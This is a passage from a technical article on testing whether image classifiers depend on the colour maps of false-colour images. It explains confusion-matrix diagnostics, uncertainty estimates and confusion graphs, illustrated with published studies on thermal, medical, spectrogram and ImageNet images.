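This argument is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. Sainsbury-Martinez and colleagues published no accuracies for the individual maps, so the size of the differences is unknown. Matplotlib classes both viridis and the single-hue maps as sequential, and the sequential maps differed little from one another in Gwinn and colleagues' experiment. Differences in the amount of training data may explain some of the disagreement. The planet networks had as few as 50 examples of a feature, some of them artificial, and a network with few examples is less likely to learn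 that the same pattern can appear in different colours.

Neither study shows what happens when the colour map changes, because each network was trained and tested on images with the same map. Gwinn and colleagues measured accuracy for 176 maps this way. They did not test the 176 × 175 = 30,800 combinations of training and test map in which the two maps differ.

Accuracy can be much lower when the training and test colours differ. On the coloured digits, it fell from 99% with matching colours to as low as 21% with different ones. A network can therefore classify images very well in the colour map used for training but poorly in every other. Researchers who have already trained a network for each map can measure the missing values for mismatched maps without further training, by testing each network on the others' images.

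### Evidence on changed colour maps

A test on thermal images suggests that changing the colour map can be harmless. In *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods*, Gallagher and Oughton (2022) trained detectors to find people, cars and trucks in thermal images that used the "fusion" map, which shows the hottest objects in orange and the coolest in purple. They then ran a detector on video that used the greyscale "black-hot" map, and report that its confidence levels were "almost identical". The switch removed all hue and made the hottest objects dark, so the detector must have relied largely on outlines or other features that both maps preserve.

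The check was informal, though, and Gallagher and Oughton gave no numbers. Confidence is also a poor substitute for recall, because objects that the detector misses have no confidence score. Suppose a video shows 100 people, and a detector finds 90 of them in one colour map and 45 in another, with an average confidence of 0.8 both times. Its recall has halved, but its average confidence hasn't changed. The training may also have helped, because some of the detectors learned from extra copies of the images that emphasised edges, which would encourage reliance on outlines.

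Birdsong provides weaker evidence. Faruqui, McIntire and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability of CNN Based Classification Models for Acoustic Signal*, classified spectrograms of two regional song variants of Bewick's wren. Accuracy was 93.2% with black backgrounds, 94.0% with white ones and 94.8% with a mixture. Faruqui and colleagues take this as a sign that varied images make a network more robust. But the test set had 806 recordings, which gives each figure a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points. The differences may therefore be due to chance.

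The results for black and white backgrounds also come from separately trained networks, so they compare choices of background and don't measure the effect of changing it after training. Faruqui and colleagues did not report how a network trained on black backgrounds performed on white ones. The mixed result does show that one network can handle both backgrounds if trained on both.

The most direct evidence on the effect of changing the colour map comes from vision-language models. *Mutual Colormap Dependence* (2026) tested four leading models on chest X-rays in different colour maps and told them to ignore colour. All four still changed their answers with the map, which affected both their accuracy and how often they declined to answer.

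Answers can vary by chance, so the paper compared the variation across six answers to recoloured versions of an X-ray with the variation across six answers to a single version. It also cites ThermEval, a study of thermal images, which found that such models performed inconsistently when the colour maps changed.

The results range from almost no effect to near-total failure, and no study has established which features of a task or training set determine the outcome. For now, the only way to know how a particular network will respond is to test it.

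### A checklist for false-colour images

One thing to check is whether the raw values are available. They often are, even when researchers train on pictures. For example, *Machine Learning Algorithms to Detect Subclinical Keratoconus* (Maile, Li and colleagues, 2021) reviews 26 studies on the early detection of keratoconus, a disease in which the cornea thins and bulges. The software on the instruments that measure the cornea produces both numbers and coloured maps, and only two of the studies gave the maps to a convolutional network.

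In *Diagnosability of Keratoconus Using Deep Learning With Placido Disk-Based Corneal Topography*, Kamiya, Ayatsuka and colleagues (2021) defend the use of coloured maps by arguing that a few summary numbers do not show where the cornea is distorted. The full grid of measured curvatures would also show this, in more detail. Their maps changed colour only every 5 dioptres, but the average steepest curvature differed by just 1.7 dioptres between healthy eyes (44.6) and eyes with the mildest grade of the disease (46.3). Their network labelled 9 of the 54 cases in that grade as healthy, and the coarse colour steps may have contributed to these errors.

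If only the images were kept, some of the original values may be impossible to recover. For example, according to *Spectrogram features for audio and speech analysis*, the audio editor Audacity shows everything above −20 decibels as white.

*The record should include the colour map and its limits.* Changing the values at the two ends of the scale changes what each colour means. In viridis, 25 °C is green on a scale from 10 to 35 °C, slate blue on one from 20 to 45 °C and yellow on one from 15 to 25 °C. Software that fits the scale to each image can therefore give the same temperature different colours, even with the same map. Kamiya and colleagues avoided this by using the same scale for every eye.

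Other spectrogram settings also affect accuracy. In *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models*, Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich (2022) varied the number of sound samples in each frequency calculation for their spectrograms. They used a separate network for each setting, and accuracy on a ten-class collection of sounds ranged from 80.6% to 85.2%.

Once the colour map is recorded for every image, the tester can also count how often each map occurs in each class. If one hospital uses jet and sends most of the diseased cases, while another uses viridis and sends most of the healthy ones, the map predicts the diagnosis and the classifier can use its colours as a shortcut.

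**Overlaid text and legends** In a sample of results from the coloured solar detector, Birch and colleagues found two cases where it had marked the printed date and time as a prominence. A legend can be a more serious problem. If the software fits the scale to each image, the numbers beside the colour bar show the highest value, and a network might learn to use them. Kamiya and colleagues removed the colour bar before training. If the network is already trained, the tester can cover the text and legend in the test images and see whether the predictions change.

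*Testing a second map.* The tester should redraw the same values with the same limits in another map, preferably one that the software's users are likely to choose. Redrawing them in the original map with different limits shows whether the network depends on the scale. Kamiya and colleagues' network correctly identified 168 of 170 healthy eyes and 169 of 179 diseased ones, an accuracy of 96.6%. But all its training images, including 3,390 maps used for pretraining, came from one manufacturer's instruments, and the researchers did not test it with another colour scale. A clinic with different equipment would have to run that test before relying on the network.

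## Reading the confusion matrix after a recolouring

Classifiers that fail for different reasons can have the same accuracy after a recolouring. The wrong labels in the confusion matrix often narrow down the cause.

### Four failures with the same accuracy

The table below contains four invented matrices, each with four classes of 100 images. Each cell gives the number of images that the classifier labelled 1, 2, 3 and 4, in that order.

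| True class | Even spread | Single column | Cycle | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 25, 75, 0, 0 |
| 2 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 100, 0 | 75, 25, 0, 0 |
| 3 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0, 0, 25, 75 |
| 4 | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 100, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 100, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 75, 25 |

Each of the four classifiers labelled 100 of the 400 images correctly, an accuracy of 25%, which is the same as guessing. Three other measures distinguish them. In the formulas, rᵢ is the share of images that belong to class i, cⱼ is the share that received label j, and pᵢⱼ is the share that belong to class i and received label j.

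The entropy of the predictions measures how evenly the classifier uses its labels:

H = −Σ cⱼ log₂ cⱼ.

It is 0 bits if every image gets the same label and 2 bits if four labels are equally common. Mutual information measures how much the predicted label reveals about the true class:

I = Σ pᵢⱼ log₂ [pᵢⱼ / (rᵢ cⱼ)],

where empty cells count as zero. It is 0 if labels and classes are unrelated. With four equally common classes it can reach 2 bits, which means that anyone who knew the label could work out the class.

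The last measure is accuracy after the best relabelling. The tester reassigns the class names among the classifier's outputs, using each name once, and keeps the assignment that gives the most correct answers. With four classes, there are only 24 assignments to try. For larger matrices, the function `linear_sum_assignment` in the Python library SciPy finds the best one quickly.

The swapped pairs serve as an example. Every row and column adds up to 100, so rᵢcⱼ is always 1/4 × 1/4 = 0.0625. In the four cells with 25 images, pᵢⱼ is 25 / 400 = 0.0625 as well, and since log₂ 1 = 0, these cells add nothing. In the four cells with 75 images, pᵢⱼ is 0.1875, three times as large. The mutual information is therefore

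I = 4 × 0.1875 × log₂ 3 = 0.75 × 1.585 = 1.19 bits.

Exchanging the names within each pair makes 300 of the 400 answers correct, or 75%.

| Measure | Even spread | Single column | Cycle | Swapped pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy of predictions | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Mutual information | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits | 1.19 bits |
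| Accuracy after best relabelling | 25% | 25% | 100% | 75% |

Cohen's kappa is a popular correction of accuracy for chance. *Predicting student outcomes using digital logs of learning behaviors* gives the formula

κ = 1 − (1 − pₒ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the accuracy and pₑ is the accuracy expected by chance, Σ rᵢcᵢ. With four equally common classes, pₑ is 1/4 whichever labels the classifier prefers, so kappa is 0 for all four matrices. When classes are equal in size, kappa is only accuracy on another scale and cannot help with the diagnosis.

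Valverde-Albacete and Peláez-Moreno (2014), in *100% Classification Accuracy Considered Harmful*, show that accuracy and mutual information can also disagree in practice. They reanalysed a competition in which entrants used magnetic recordings of the brain to identify which of five types of video a person was watching. The winner had an accuracy of 68.0% and mutual information of 0.95 bits. Another entry had a lower accuracy, 62.2%, but higher mutual information, 1.03 bits. The matrix with the most mutual information reflected the division of the videos into three types of short clip and two of long clip, but the winner's matrix did not.

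However, mutual information should not replace accuracy as a score. *Evaluation of Performance Measures for Classifiers Comparison* (2011) points out that a two-class classifier that is always wrong gets the same top value as one that is always right. Mutual information is still useful for diagnosis, because it distinguishes a classifier that can no longer tell the classes apart from one that can but consistently gives them the wrong labels.

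### What each pattern suggests

An even spread of errors suggests that the information needed to tell the classes apart was lost. The recolouring may have made the shapes illegible, or the network's untrained weights may have scrambled them, as probably happened with the red and blue digits. Training a second network on the new colours can distinguish these cases.

A classifier that uses only colour can produce an evenly spread confusion matrix that looks like the result of random guessing. Suppose each of four classes had its own colour in training, and the test set contains 25 images of every class in each of the four colours. The classifier assigns each image to the class that had that colour in training, so every cell of the matrix contains 25 images.

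A single full column suggests a default class, which the classifier outputs when an image has no features it can use. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) describes how this may happen. In its experiments, unfamiliar images produced weaker signals in a network's later layers. The output then depended mostly on the constants that each layer adds, and these constants alone produced roughly the class proportions of the training set. A class that was much more common in training therefore becomes the default, but if all classes were equally common, their scores are nearly tied and a tiny difference can decide the label. The experiments covered shifts such as added noise and sketches in place of photographs but did not test recolouring separately, so it is uncertain how often this happens with new colours.

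The other likely cause of a single column is a colour shortcut combined with a test set in one colour. If class 1 was red in training and every test image is red, a classifier that relies on colour will assign them all to class 1. Confidence gives a hint, since it should be low under Kang and colleagues' mechanism and would usually be high with a strong colour shortcut. Repeating the test in another colour is more reliable, because the predictions move to a different column if the cause is a colour shortcut but stay in the same one if it is a default class.

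In the cycle, the classifier still separates the four classes perfectly. For example, it labels every image of class 2 as 3, and gives that label to no other image. Only the names are wrong, so renaming three outputs would raise accuracy from 25% to 100%. *Information-Theoretic Measures for Objective Evaluation of Classifications* (2011) notes that exchanging labels can eliminate some misclassifications.

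The usual explanation for such a cycle is that the classifier identifies classes by colour. The cycle would occur if each class had its own colour in training and the tester then gave class 2 the colour of class 3, class 3 that of class 4, and class 4 that of class 2. The classifier could produce it without using shape at all, because every class still has its own colour in the test set. A programming error can have the same effect, for example if the software numbers the folders of recoloured images in a different order. Running unchanged images through the same steps would reveal such an error.

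Swapped pairs suggest that the classifier used only colour to tell the two classes apart, as it might with lemons and limes. The classifier never confuses classes 1 and 2 with classes 3 and 4, so it must still have some information about shape or texture, unless the two pairs also differ in their new colours. If the recolouring had only removed the colour difference within each pair, the classifier would have to guess between the two classes, giving an accuracy of about 50% and mutual information of 1 bit. An error rate of 75% means that the new colours led the classifier to choose the wrong class in the pair, as when a recolouring turns yellow fruit green and green fruit yellow.

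Lower contrast can also make a classifier confuse similar classes. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (Islam, Kristiadi and Milani, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a dog. As the contrast falls, the details of the fur, snout and ears disappear, and the remaining silhouette looks like a black cat. A control image with the same loss of contrast but the original hues shows whether contrast alone explains the confusion.

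### Comparing the matrices before and after

Real matrices usually mix these patterns and also contain errors that have nothing to do with the recolouring. The difference matrix removes most of the old errors. The tester calculates it from the same images before and after:

1. Row-normalise both matrices.
2. Subtract the matrix before recolouring from the one after it.
3. Sort the cells off the diagonal from the largest increase to the largest decrease.
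4. Look at the images behind the largest increases.
5. Compare the column totals before and after.
6. Make a separate matrix for each test colour.

The classifier of the digits 1, 4 and 7 from the first section can serve as an example. Suppose that its row-normalised matrix after a recolouring is as follows, with the change from the original matrix in brackets:

| True digit | Predicted 1 | Predicted 4 | Predicted 7 |
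|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 (−0.05) | 0.02 (0) | 0.13 (+0.05) |
| 4 | 0.10 (0) | 0.40 (−0.40) | 0.50 (+0.40) |
| 7 | 0.42 (+0.02) | 0.00 (0) | 0.58 (−0.02) |

The numbers in brackets are the difference matrix. Its diagonal shows the change in each class's recall, and each row adds up to zero because every image that leaves one cell enters another in the same row. After the recolouring there are two large confusions, 4s labelled 7 (50%) and 7s labelled 1 (42%). Only the first is new. The classifier already labelled 40% of the 7s as 1s before the recolouring, so the second needs a different explanation.

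Zhang, Isola and Efros (2016), in *Colorful Image Colorization*, used this method on a network that adds colour to grey photographs. To find which mistakes the artificial colours caused in a separate classifier, they compared its confusions on about 48,000 ImageNet photographs in their original and artificial colours. They sorted the off-diagonal differences and, for each pair of classes near the top, picked out the photographs that the classifier confused only after recolouring. In one such group, the network had coloured minibuses yellow and the classifier took them for school buses. They counted a confusion whenever the wrong class was among the classifier's five best guesses, so the rows of their matrices do not add up to 1.

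Subtracting one confusion matrix from the other can hide changes that cancel out. If five images leave a cell and five others enter it, the difference is zero. Islam and colleagues avoid a similar problem with an option to keep only images that all their classifiers labelled correctly before the change. In a recolouring test with one classifier, any error on such images is new. But this filter removes the hardest images, so the recolouring may seem less harmful than it is.

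The column totals show whether the classifier now predicts some labels too often. In the example, it labels 67 images as 7, up from 43, and 22 as 4, down from 42. Such imbalances are common when images change. *Panda* (2025) examines predictions on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with blur, noise and other damage. Each of the ten classes makes up a tenth of the images, but the classifier often predicted certain classes far more than a tenth of the time. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026) explains that the boundaries between classes stay where they were after training while the features of the images shift, so some classes gain ambiguous images that belong to others.

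If a classifier often predicts one label after a recolouring, a colour shortcut is a more likely explanation when that class had the test colour in training. The frequency of the label alone doesn't prove a shortcut.

### Splitting the matrix by colour

A matrix that pools several test colours can hide a strong dependence on colour, as the even spread showed. A separate matrix for each colour would reveal it, because all the red images would be in one column, all the blue ones in another, and so on.

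In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) gave each of the ten MNIST digits its own average colour in training, with some random variation. They then coloured all the test digits in shades of one of these colours, drew a confusion matrix, and repeated this for each colour. The matrices of an ordinarily trained network had vertical stripes, meaning that the network gave images of many different digits the same label.

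The 1s were teal (0, 128, 128) and the 3s a similar blue (0, 149, 182), and the matrices for these two colours had some of the same stripes. A colour can thus lead the classifier to predict a class whose training colour was merely close to it. Similarly, if the classifier assigns most images in an unseen orange to the class that was red in training, it may be treating orange as a kind of red.

A simpler table is often enough, with a row for each test colour instead of each true class, and a column for each predicted label. For the classifier that used only colour, all 100 images in each row fall in one cell. The mutual information between colour and predicted label is 2 bits, and between true class and predicted label it is 0. For a classifier that ignores colour, all the rows are alike if every colour contains the same mix of classes.

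### Colour-following and shape-following rates

When the tester has reassigned colours between classes, two rates summarise the result. The colour-following rate is the share of recoloured images assigned to the class that had their new colour in training. The shape-following rate is the share assigned to their true class. Both rates should include only images whose new colour belonged to a different class in training, because a correct answer on any other image would count towards both.

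Suppose each of ten digits had its own colour in training. The test set has 100 images of each digit, ten in every colour. Of these 1,000 images, 100 have their usual colour and 900 are conflicting. Two classifiers give these labels to the conflicting images:

| Label given | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Class of the new colour | 612 (68%) | 90 (10%) |
| True class | 198 (22%) | 198 (22%) |
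| Any other class | 90 (10%) | 612 (68%) |

If both classifiers also label 99 of the 100 images in their usual colours correctly, each has an accuracy of (198 + 99) / 1,000, or 29.7%, on the whole test set. But classifier A has a colour-following rate of 68%, while classifier B's is 10%, the rate expected from guessing. A has learned a colour shortcut, whereas B fails because the unusual combinations of colour and shape disrupt it in some other way, and its remaining errors need further examination.

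The share of other labels can be used to correct the rates for guessing. If classifier A guesses at random on a share g of the images, about eight in ten guesses will be neither the true class nor the colour's class. These other labels make up 10% of the total, so 0.8 × g = 10% and g = 12.5%. Guessing therefore adds about 1.25 percentage points to each rate, and subtracting this leaves about 67% for colour and 21% for shape. This assumes that all the other labels came from guesses, but the classifier may have given some of them because it confused similar colours, such as the teal and blue in Kim and colleagues' experiment.

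With only two classes, the two rates always add up to 100% and guessing gives 50% for each, so a colour-following rate of 50% is not evidence of a shortcut.

Shape may still have contributed when a network chooses the class that matches the colour. Sarkar and colleagues describe an orange 0 that their network labelled 2 mainly because of its colour, though units that responded to the shapes of certain 2s also contributed slightly. The rates do not apply to colours that belonged to no class in training.

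### How uncertain a cell is

A confusion matrix spreads the test images over many cells, so each number is less certain than the overall accuracy. The standard error of a recall r measured on n images is

√(r(1 − r) / n).

For a recall of 50% on 100 images, the standard error is √(0.25 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points, and a 95% interval extends about 10 points either way. Splitting those images among ten test colours leaves ten in each row and raises the standard error to 16 points. A single cell in a split matrix is then almost meaningless, but a column total for one colour is still calculated from all the images in that colour, which is 100 images in the example with ten digits.

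The formula fails at the extremes. If the classifier gets all 100 images right, the formula gives a standard error of zero. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, runs from 96.3% to 100% in this case.

Bootstrapping is another way to get an interval that works for almost any quantity calculated from the matrix. The computer draws a new set of images at random from the test set, with replacement, recalculates the quantity, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which the 25th and 975th of the 1,000 sorted results form a 95% interval. For a difference matrix, each draw should keep an image's two predictions together. If the test set contains several recoloured versions of one photograph, each draw should include all of them or none.

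Bootstrapping also has problems with small counts. An empty cell stays empty in every draw, so its interval has zero width, even though a cell with a true rate of 1% would be empty in more than a third of samples of 100 images. In *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026), Wilson intervals for accuracy were more reliable than three kinds of bootstrap interval, but the difference was small with 50 images or more. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) recommends a Bayesian method, the Dirichlet-multinomial, when any cell has fewer than ten images. One common version starts with one imaginary image in every cell. For an empty cell in a row of 100 images and ten classes, the interval then extends to about 3.3%.

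Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2024), in *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix*, also fill empty cells, but they use the network's scores for every class and not only its final labels. They pooled 120 distorted versions of the MNIST test set. The value for each pair of digits depends on the one image of the first digit whose scores came closest to those typical of the second. A single odd or mislabelled image can therefore determine a cell, so the matrix is a poor guide to how often the network confuses two digits.

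Picking out the largest cell creates a further problem. A matrix with ten classes has 90 off-diagonal cells. Suppose each class has 100 images and the true rate of every confusion is 2%, so that no pair of classes is special. The chance that a particular cell contains six or more images is 1.5%, but the chance that at least one of the 90 does is

1 − (1 − 0.0155)⁹⁰ ≈ 75%.

A tester who reports the largest cell will therefore usually find a confusion that looks three times as common as the rest. With the Bonferroni correction, the threshold is 0.05 / 90, or about 0.0006, and a cell would need nine images to be significant. Alternatively, the tester can choose the cell using half of the images and measure it on the other half. Naming the expected confusion in advance is better still. This is possible when, for instance, one class will be given the other's training colour. The McNemar test described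 earlier can then compare the images that entered the cell with those that left it.

Chance also inflates mutual information. If labels and classes are unrelated, the expected value is not zero but approximately

(k − 1)² / (2N ln 2) bits

for k classes and N images. For the four invented matrices this would be only 0.016 bits. With 100 classes of 100 images the formula becomes inaccurate, but chance alone would produce well over half a bit. Shuffling the predicted labels among the images and recalculating shows how much to expect. The best relabelling is too optimistic for the same reason, because it selects whichever cells happen to be large.

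Accuracy can be misleading when classes differ in size. If one class has 900 images and another 100, a classifier that always chooses the larger one is 90% accurate. Its kappa is correctly zero, but Delgado and Tibau (2019), in *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification*, identify other unbalanced cases in which the worse of two classifiers has the higher kappa. A tester can instead calculate the entropy, mutual information and column totals from the row-normalised matrix, which gives every class the same weight. Row normalisation hides the class sizes, so the table should also show the number of images in each class.

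### Matrices with hundreds of classes

ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 999,000 off-diagonal cells, far too many to read. Fröhlich and colleagues' GRAPHIC method turns the matrix into a confusion graph. Each class is a point, and arrows run from each true class only to the wrong labels its images received. Each arrow's weight is the row-normalised value of the cell, so a thick arrow from maple to oak means that the classifier labelled a large share of the maples as oaks.

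The arrows show the direction of each error, which matters for recolouring. If the classifier often labels maples as oaks but rarely labels oaks as maples, a graph with plain lines would average the two rates and make the first error look less common than it is.

A class's out-degree is the total weight of the arrows leaving it, which equals one minus its recall. Its in-degree is the total weight of the arrows entering it. A class with a very high in-degree is called a hub and corresponds to a full column in the confusion matrix. In the single-column example, class 1 has an in-degree of 3 and every other class has 0. Hubs can be partly accidental. Early in training, Fröhlich and colleagues' networks had a few strong hubs, and changing the order of the training images changed some of them, so a tester who finds a hub after a recolouring should check whether it also appears in other training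 runs.

Groups of classes that the classifier confuses with one another are called communities. An algorithm finds them by maximising the modularity,

Q = (1/t) Σ (Cᵢⱼ − outᵢ × inⱼ / t),

where Cᵢⱼ is the weight of the arrow from class i to class j, t is the total weight of all arrows, and the sum covers all pairs of classes in the same group, including each class with itself. The subtracted term is the weight expected if arrows with the same totals ran at random.

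For the swapped pairs, the four arrows each weigh 0.75, so the total weight t is 3. All of this weight lies within the two pairs, but half of it would lie there if the arrows were random, so Q is (3 − 1.5) / 3 = 0.5. Researchers often treat Q values above 0.3 as evidence of real groups. For the even spread, no grouping gives a Q above zero.

GRAPHIC also builds graphs for a network's earlier layers by training a simple classifier on each layer's features and recording its confusions. Some confusions are easier to see in the earlier layers than in the final output, but training these classifiers can take hours per layer. A recolouring test can begin with the ordinary confusion matrix, which needs no extra training.

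To see only the confusions that the recolouring added, the tester can draw the graph from the positive off-diagonal cells of the difference matrix. This adapts the method, which Fröhlich and colleagues did not use to compare two sets of colours. The negative cells need a separate graph because the modularity formula assumes positive weights.

Large graphs still become cluttered. Fröhlich and colleagues suggest hiding 20% or 40% of the arrows in the drawing while calculating everything from the full matrix. They also suggest viewing one community at a time, or merging each community into a single point and adding up the arrows between communities.

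Merging classes into communities also reduces uncertainty. The usual ImageNet test set has 50 photographs per class, so a recall of 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points. A community of 20 classes has 1,000 photographs, which reduces the standard error for a share of 50% to 1.6 points. The tester should form the communities from the matrix produced before recolouring or from separate images, because groups chosen to fit the new errors will make those errors look more organised than they are.

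## Tracing confusions to colour, and what the matrix cannot show

A large off-diagonal cell in a confusion matrix may lead a tester to suspect that a classifier relies on colour. Fröhlich and colleagues tested such a suspicion on a ResNet-50 they had trained on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-pixel-wide photographs in 100 classes. The network was about 70% accurate. It often labelled maples as oaks and, less often, oaks as maples.

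### Maples and oaks

Many of the maples in the collection had red or yellow autumn leaves, while most of the oaks were green. The researchers suspected that the network was using leaf colour, so they recoloured ten trees by hand in an image editor.

| Trees | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn maples turned green | 3 | Two became "oak" and one "willow" |
| Green maples recoloured | 2 | One changed from "oak" to "maple"; one stayed "maple", its probability rising from 14.6% to 15.7% |
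| Oaks recoloured | 5 | Two became "maple"; three stayed "oak", with a higher probability of "maple" |

Six of the ten labels changed, and one of the changes corrected an error. All ten results were in the expected direction, including the four in which the label stayed the same. If leaf colour had no effect, this would happen by chance about once in 1,024 tries.

Ten trees are enough to show that colour influences this network, but not how much of the confusion it explains. At 32 pixels the leaves are hardly visible, so the network might confuse many maples and oaks whatever their colour. Recolouring all 100 maples and 100 oaks in the test set would show how much the counts in the two cells change. The test also had no control for the editing. Repainting some trees in their own colours would have shown whether traces of the editing affect the network's answers.

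Other confusions in the same network probably have different causes. In an earlier layer, the features of flatfish were often mistaken for those of men, but not the reverse. Many of the flatfish photographs show an angler holding up the catch. The network also confused boys, girls and babies. When Fröhlich and colleagues asked 31 people to label those photographs, they confused the same three classes, and they gave 17% of the repeated photographs a different label the second time. The matrix alone does not show whether a confusion comes from a colour cue, a misleading background or an ambiguous label. To find out, someone has to look at the images, guess the cause and then change only that feature.

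### Yellow buses and reddish dogs

The minibuses that a colouring network turned yellow and a classifier then mistook for school buses are a similar case with better controls. Zhang and colleagues compared two versions of the same photographs. The network kept each photograph's lightness and added only colour, so brightness is unlikely to explain the new errors. Other new confusions were between related animals. For example, the network consistently gave grey foxes the wrong colour, and the classifier then mistook them for another species.

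These errors would not have been visible from accuracy alone. On 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the VGG16 classifier was right 68.3% of the time with the original colours, 52.7% in greyscale and 56.0% with colours from a later version of the colouring network. Automatic colouring therefore improved accuracy overall compared with greyscale, but reduced it for some classes. The classes that gained most included oranges, goldfinches and green snakes, whose colours are easy to guess and help to identify them. Modems and clothes were among those that lost most, because they can be almost any colour and the colouring network often gave them a patchy mixture of red and blue.

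Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019) ran the opposite experiment in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, removing the yellow from school buses. Their clue that the colour mattered came from a method they had developed, which searches pixel by pixel and channel by channel for the smallest part of an image that is enough to preserve a network's prediction. When they applied it to a VGG16, the remaining parts were mostly yellow for school buses but mainly edges for minivans, often without the original colour.

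To check this, the researchers reordered the colour channels in two ways. One rotates every hue by a third of the colour wheel and the other does the same in the opposite direction, so a yellow bus becomes cyan or magenta. They then took the photographs that the network had labelled correctly, counted how many kept their label under each reordering, and averaged the two results.

| Class | Correct before | Still correct |
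|---|---|---|
| Redbone (a reddish-brown dog) | 31 | 0% |
| Orange | 35 | 1.4% |
| School bus | 42 | 8.3% |
| Minivan | 21 | 83.3% |
| Goblet | 26 | 96.2% |
| African chameleon | 40 | 96.3% |
| Zebra | 47 | 100% |

Together, the two experiments are strong evidence that the classifier relies on yellow to recognise school buses. Adding yellow made it label some minibuses as school buses, and removing yellow made it mislabel most school buses. In 80 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, the classifier lost at least three quarters of its correct answers.

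The high scores are harder to interpret. Reordering the channels leaves black, white and grey unchanged, so a zebra looks almost the same afterwards, and its score of 100% does not show that the network would recognise a green zebra. The Weimaraner, a grey dog, and the Sealyham terrier, a white one, also kept nearly all their correct labels, probably for the same reason. The chameleon's score is better evidence that colour mattered little, because chameleons are often green.

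These percentages cover only photographs that the network classified correctly before the swap. They are not accuracies, because they leave out photographs that it misclassified before the swap and might have classified correctly afterwards. They also describe only the diagonal of the confusion matrix. None of the 31 redbones kept its label, but the percentages do not show what the network called them instead. If most became another breed of hound, the network still recognised the kind of dog and needed colour only to tell the breed. If they were scattered over unrelated classes, the new colours disrupted much more. The redbone row of the full matrix would show which of these happened.

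### One class in seven

A shift in the images can make a classifier worse at recognising one class without affecting the others. The clearest published example involves a change of microscope rather than colour. Lu, Schormann and colleagues (2019), in *The Cells Out of Sample (COOS) dataset and benchmarks*, collected 132,209 images of mouse cells. In each cell, a fluorescent protein marks one of seven structures, which the classifier has to name. The researchers trained a convolutional network called DeepLoc on cells from several plates (trays of small wells in which cells grow), then tested it on cells from the same plates, from later experiments and from a different microscope.

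With the new microscope, the average error over the seven classes rose from 1.2% to 5.4%. Nearly all the increase came from one class, the early endosomes, which are small compartments that sort material entering the cell. Their recall fell from 98.9% to 68.4%, while recall for every other class stayed above 97%. Without the endosomes, the average error would have fallen from 1.2% to about 1.1%.

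The row for early endosomes changed as follows. The Golgi apparatus and the endoplasmic reticulum (ER) are two of the other structures.

| Test images | Endosome | Golgi | ER | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same plates as in training | 98.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Later experiments | 75.6% | 5.2% | 17.7% | 1.5% |
| Different microscope | 68.4% | 23.5% | 7.8% | 0.4% |

The same class failed both times, but the most common wrong label was ER in the later experiments and Golgi with the new microscope. A tester who had seen only the first failure would have looked for the second in the wrong cell of the matrix. Results from one palette may predict the errors in another just as poorly.

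Comparing classifiers can narrow down the cause. Two other classifiers, built on features from differently trained networks, also labelled many endosomes from the new microscope as Golgi (26% and 17%), which suggests that the cause lies in the images themselves. Recall on the Golgi fell to 87% for one of the two but stayed at 98% for the other, so that drop depends more on the features.

Lu and colleagues noticed that typical endosomes looked different in the new images, and suggested that the shape of the cells or the microscope's lighting may explain this. We can't tell which from their data, because the old and new images show different cells. All the images of a class from the new microscope also came from a single plate, so something unusual about the endosomes' plate could have produced the same row in the matrix. A recolouring test avoids this problem by using the same images twice.

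### The green-digit network's 4s and 0s

The classifier trained on green digits also made more errors on some digits than others, although colour was unrelated to the digit in all of its datasets. Elavarthi and colleagues found that it consistently gave many correct answers for 4 and the fewest for 0. They suspect a cause other than colour but do not identify one.

One possibility is that the network could still recognise a 4 in unfamiliar colours. Another is that it labelled most unfamiliar images as 4, in which case the actual 4s would be right by default. The correct counts are the same either way, as these invented figures for 1,000 images of each digit show:

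| | 4 recognised | 4 as default |
|---|---|---|
| 4s labelled 4 | 600 | 600 |
| Other digits labelled 4 | 150 | 5,400 |
| All images labelled 4 | 750 | 6,000 |
| Precision for 4 | 80% | 10% |

If the column for the predicted label 4 contains few other digits, the network recognises 4s. If it contains about 60% of every digit, the network has learned nothing about 4s that still works after the recolouring. The column for 0 would likewise show whether the network still used that label at all. Elavarthi and colleagues published the correct counts as a chart, without the full matrix, so neither column can be checked.

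Even the full matrix would not show differences within a class. In the banded images, the green band may be at the top, middle or bottom. The network's 21% accuracy on these images could mean about 21% for each position, or 63% for one position and 0% for the other two. The maple row has the same problem because it contains both red trees and green ones. Splitting each row by colour helps only if the tester knows which colours matter and has recorded them.

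### Confident errors

A confusion matrix counts low-confidence and high-confidence mistakes equally. On the banded digits, the green-digit network's average confidence in its wrong answers was between 93% and 95% for every digit. For 0, 1, 6, 8 and 9, it was more confident when wrong than when right. For instance, its average confidence was 84% on the 0s it classified correctly and 93% on the 0s it misread.

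The high confidence of these errors suggests that they came from the untrained weights for red and blue, whereas low confidence would have suggested a default answer. Confident errors are also not proof of a colour shortcut, because this network made them without one.

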